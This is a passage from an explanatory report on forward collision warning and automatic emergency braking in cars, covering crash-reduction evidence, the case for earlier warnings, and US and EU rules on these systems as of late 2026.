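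Drivers can also respond in ways that AEB does not, for example by changing lanes or easing off the accelerator well before hard braking is necessary. AEB is less effective in some conditions. In the 2022 PARTS study, FCW with AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 50% on straight roads, 34% on curves and 24% where the speed limit was under 25 mph. Many systems do not operate at the lowest speeds. The reduction was 34% for drivers aged 75 and over, although the study does not explain why.

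Longer warnings may not fill these gaps, since a camera that loses the car ahead on a bend cannot warn about it. Early warnings therefore make most sense as an addition to AEB, for hazards that the camera can see but that are still too uncertain to justify braking.

### Why the crash figures do not cover longer anticipation

The warnings in these studies are mainly about a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and official US tests require them only 2.0 to 2.4 seconds before a collision. Anticipation systems aim to predict a wider range of accidents, including those involving vehicles that pull out of side roads or cut in. The small benefit of pedestrian AEB suggests that results for rear-end crashes apply poorly to hazards from the side, although darkness and the limits of early systems may also have reduced that benefit.

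The studies also compare cars that warn with cars that do not, and none compares an earlier warning with a later one. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in a simulator and found that the early alarm prevented more collisions, but its alarms were always correct. On the road, an earlier alarm has to rely on a less certain forecast, and the extra false alarms could reduce the trust that makes drivers respond.

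Earlier warnings would also have fewer crashes left to prevent in cars that already have forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). For every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without either system, about 51 still happen with both. If earlier warnings prevented 16% of those, the share that FCW alone prevented in cars without AEB, they would prevent about eight more. The true number is probably smaller, because the remaining crashes are those that existing sensors and drivers handled badly.

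In principle, a carmaker could test directly whether earlier alarms prevent more crashes. It could use a software update to give an earlier alarm to randomly chosen cars of the same model, then compare their crashes with those of the rest. Detecting a further 5% reduction would take about 6,100 crashes in the group with the ordinary alarm. PARTS already has data on far more crashes than that, but a single model would take many years to reach that number. Random assignment would also remove the difference between owners that complicates the existing studies.

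### The rules at the end of 2026

According to the Federal Register, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, the US standard on warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), in May 2024 and amended it that November to clarify the requirements for the warning's sound and visual signal. The standard requires AEB to work at speeds up to 90 mph, avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

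NHTSA has proposed the two-year extension but not adopted it, so the 2029 deadline for major carmakers still stands. The proposal would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than expected, since 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It has asked for public comments, within 60 days of the proposal's publication, on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

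Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But having AEB is very different from meeting the standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. To satisfy the pledge, a system must slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, and must give a forward warning that meets some of NHTSA's timing criteria.

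The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has petitioned a federal appeals court to review the standard. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, wrote in April that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

Under the European Union's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, all new cars must have AEB that responds to other vehicles from July 2024 and to pedestrians and cyclists from July 2026. From the latter date, new cars must also warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. This addresses late noticing even before the forward camera has detected a hazard.
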